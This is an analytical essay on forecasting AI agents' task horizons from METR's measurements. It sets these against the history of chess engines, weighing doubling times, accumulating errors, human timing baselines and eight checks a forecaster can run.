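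Agents have already been through one large change, when companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Greenblatt had thought this might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress sped up that year, but without a very large jump.

*METR Time Horizons* projected that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computation and could no longer grow so quickly. The doubling time reported in November, about 3.6 months, shows no sign of a slowdown.

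The engine record doesn't show that a new method normally produces either a smooth trend or a break. Go and chess differed in how much of the engine the new method replaced and how far the old method had fallen short, so a forecaster would do better to consider those two factors for agents than to assume either result.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Project expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially. It argues that an agent able to do any task people can do, however long, would have an unlimited horizon. An exponential trend never reaches an unlimited horizon, so the doublings must speed up at some point. It also seems odd that an agent which could reliably complete ten-year projects would need several more rounds of improvement to manage hundred-year ones.

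In the group's model, this speed-up depends on effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how large the speed-up is, and that different estimates of it can lead to vastly different predictions.

A simpler version in calendar time shows why. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. In one case every later doubling also takes 3.6 months, and in the other each takes 10% less time than the one before. A working year is 2,000 hours.

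| Time from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 127 hours | 133 hours |
| 1 year | 400 hours | 580 hours |
| 2 years | 2 working years | 28 working years |
| 3 years | 20 working years | unlimited |

After one year, the forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of twelve, so a single measurement that imprecise could not distinguish between them. For the same reason, a curve with a ceiling and one without fitted Scorpio's chess results equally well.

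The main reply is that errors accumulate. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 0.1%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. Reducing the error rate tenfold lengthens the horizon tenfold, but the horizon stays finite unless the error rate reaches zero.

People's success rates fall with task length too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits METR's curve to the results of METR's human contractors and gets a success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on one-month tasks. The one-month figure is a long extrapolation, and METR thinks the contractors had too little incentive to persist. Even so, an agent could match these contractors at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon.

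The AI Futures Project's argument works better for a horizon defined by comparison with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task on which an agent is more reliable than METR's contractors. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, about twice its ordinary horizon, and the measure had been doubling every 1.9 months. It would become unlimited once an agent was ahead of people on shorter tasks and its success rate fell no faster than theirs as tasks got longer. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date fitted this measure much better than an exponential did, but the result was sensitive to which models were included.

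The error argument also has a weakness. If random slips caused most failures, repeated runs of the same task would often give mixed results, and they usually don't. A consistent failure looks more like a missing skill, which training might supply permanently. But longer projects need more skills, so an agent is more likely to lack one, and success would still fall with length until the agent had them all.

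The claim that a 50% horizon must become unlimited seems wrong, but the doublings have sped up since 2019 and could still speed up for years. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and estimates of the doubling time have stayed near 3.5 months during 2026. If each doubling had been 10% quicker than the last, three doublings would have cut that to about 2.6 months. This is evidence for one step up to a faster rate rather than continuing acceleration, but it is mild because each estimate averages over many months and has a wide margin of error.

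Growth could also speed up if AI did more of the research that produces better AI, because each doubling would then arrive sooner even if it needed as much work as the last. In November, Lifland and colleagues based their forecasts on METR's estimate of such an acceleration at Anthropic, which they put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to rely on AI researchers alone, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. This argument does not depend on unlimited horizons, so the reply about accumulating errors does not apply to it.

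### What chess can add to this dispute

Engines' ratings passed those of the best humans around 2006 without any lasting change in the trend. This is some evidence against a sudden acceleration at human level, but it is limited. Human chess players did not determine how much further engines could improve, whereas METR's tasks come from human work and an agent might run out of them.

Chess engines have an unlimited horizon in the positions that tablebases cover. Programmers achieved this by solving those positions in advance, not by making engines search further each year. In all other positions, the horizon is still finite. An AI could similarly have no practical limit on one kind of work and a short horizon on another.

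We can learn little from chess about AI that speeds up AI research. Leela's evaluations helped train Stockfish, but people still wrote the programs and designed the chips, and stronger engines did not make them better at either.

### Where the analogy misleads

Being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it. Lewis argues that this is why ratings work so well in chess but don't transfer to the wider world. If one model beats another on 99.9% of programming problems, its odds of winning on a given problem are about 1,000 to 1, but it is not a thousand times better at programming. Unlike a chess rating, which covers the whole game, a task horizon is based on a sample of tasks that has to represent a much larger and more varied set.

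Chess results are also exact. Much of the work people want to give agents has no automatic score, and a good result may take months to recognise. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks in favour of AI, because developers can train directly on anything a program can check. This problem does not appear in the engine record, because AlphaZero was trained on the same score that people cared about. Newsroom America describes the transfer from checkable to uncheckable work as the central question about METR's update.

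There is a limit to how well chess can be played, and as engines approach it, more of their games end in draws, which shrinks the measured gaps between them. Useful work has no obvious equivalent limit, so the declining gain from searching one ply deeper is poor evidence that AI progress will slow.

These objections rule out using chess to predict how fast horizons will grow, but they weaken its lessons about measurement much less. Unequal units, differences in test conditions and mistakes in linking old results to new ones do not depend on the rules of chess, and they should be worse where scores are inexact and tasks change.

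### Why chess engines are missing from METR's chart

A serious chess game takes people several hours, and engines have been superhuman for about twenty years. Readers have therefore asked why the task-horizon chart has no point for chess far above the early language models.

METR rates general agents on its own suite of tasks. Stockfish can't read the instructions for a programming task, so it would fail the whole suite and have no meaningful horizon. A chart of the best machine at each separate job would instead show very long horizons decades ago.

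A 40-move chess game is partly one long task and partly 40 short ones, so its length as a task is also unclear. The moves have to be made in order, unlike METR's thousand separate problems, but a different grandmaster could choose each one from the position on the board.

Human time stops being a usable unit for measuring horizons once machines are far ahead of people. To measure Stockfish's horizon in chess, we would have to know how long a grandmaster needs to play as well as it does, and there may be no such length of time. The same problem would arise for general agents in any field where people could not match the agents' work, however long they took.

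### Whether horizon describes human ability

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* doubts that task horizon is a sensible measure even for people. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but nobody would call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. It also seems unhelpful to explain Isaac Newton's productivity by the length of his horizon.

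One reply in the discussion is that AI systems have different limits from people, so a measure can describe AI systems well and people badly. Chess gives some support to this, since search depth is a good measure of strength for copies of one engine, but de Groot found that it did little to distinguish grandmasters from weaker players. The reply supports using the horizon to rank agents, but not reading a one-year horizon as the ability to do whatever a person can do in a year.

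Witkin objects to METR's choice of people to time. METR recruited them mainly through its own professional network and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed and success. On issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Witkin argues that expertise may shorten long tasks more than short ones, in which case the true growth in horizons would be slower than it appears.

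We can put a limit on the effect. If a factor of 18, or 4.2 doublings, applied only to the longest tasks, the rise from GPT-2's two seconds to a 40-hour week would be 12 doublings instead of 16. The trend would survive, but its long-run doubling time would be about a third longer. The rise from GPT-5 to a 40-hour week is only 4.1 doublings, so an error that appeared entirely within that range could cancel that rise. This is an extreme case, because familiarity with the code should also help on two-hour tasks.

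### Checks that a forecaster can run

METR publishes its analysis code and data for Time Horizon 1.1, so outsiders can already run the first four of these checks. The others need new tests or records.

1. **Use one slope for every model.** Report the Elo value of a doubling beside the horizon. If separate slopes change the order of the models, treat them as tied.
2. **Plot success at fixed lengths.** Nguyen and Fithian show each model's chance of passing tasks of 15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes and so on up to 16 hours. If a horizon doubles while these chances barely move, the doubling means little.
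3. **Plot difficulty against human time.** A flat or steep stretch shows where the conversion to Elo points fails. Don't extend the trend past the longest measured task without allowing for both.
4. **Remove the influential tasks.** Recalculate without public tasks, and again with all lengths capped at eight hours. Barry's cap lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%, which suggests that a few greatly overestimated tasks were not producing the long horizons.
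5. **Vary the budget and the scaffold.** Run an old and a new model with the same scaffold and spending, then double the spending for both. This separates better models from more computation.
6. **Link the test suites.** Run several older models on every new suite. If their horizons change, the suite has changed the scale.
7. **Time experts and newcomers on the same long tasks.** If the ratio between them grows with task length, the measured doubling time is too short.
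8. **Score the two halves of a forecast separately.** Write down the horizon expected by a date, and what agents with that horizon should be able to do at work. Measure the second with uplift or completed projects, and don't change the required horizon after seeing a new model without recording the change as a failed prediction.
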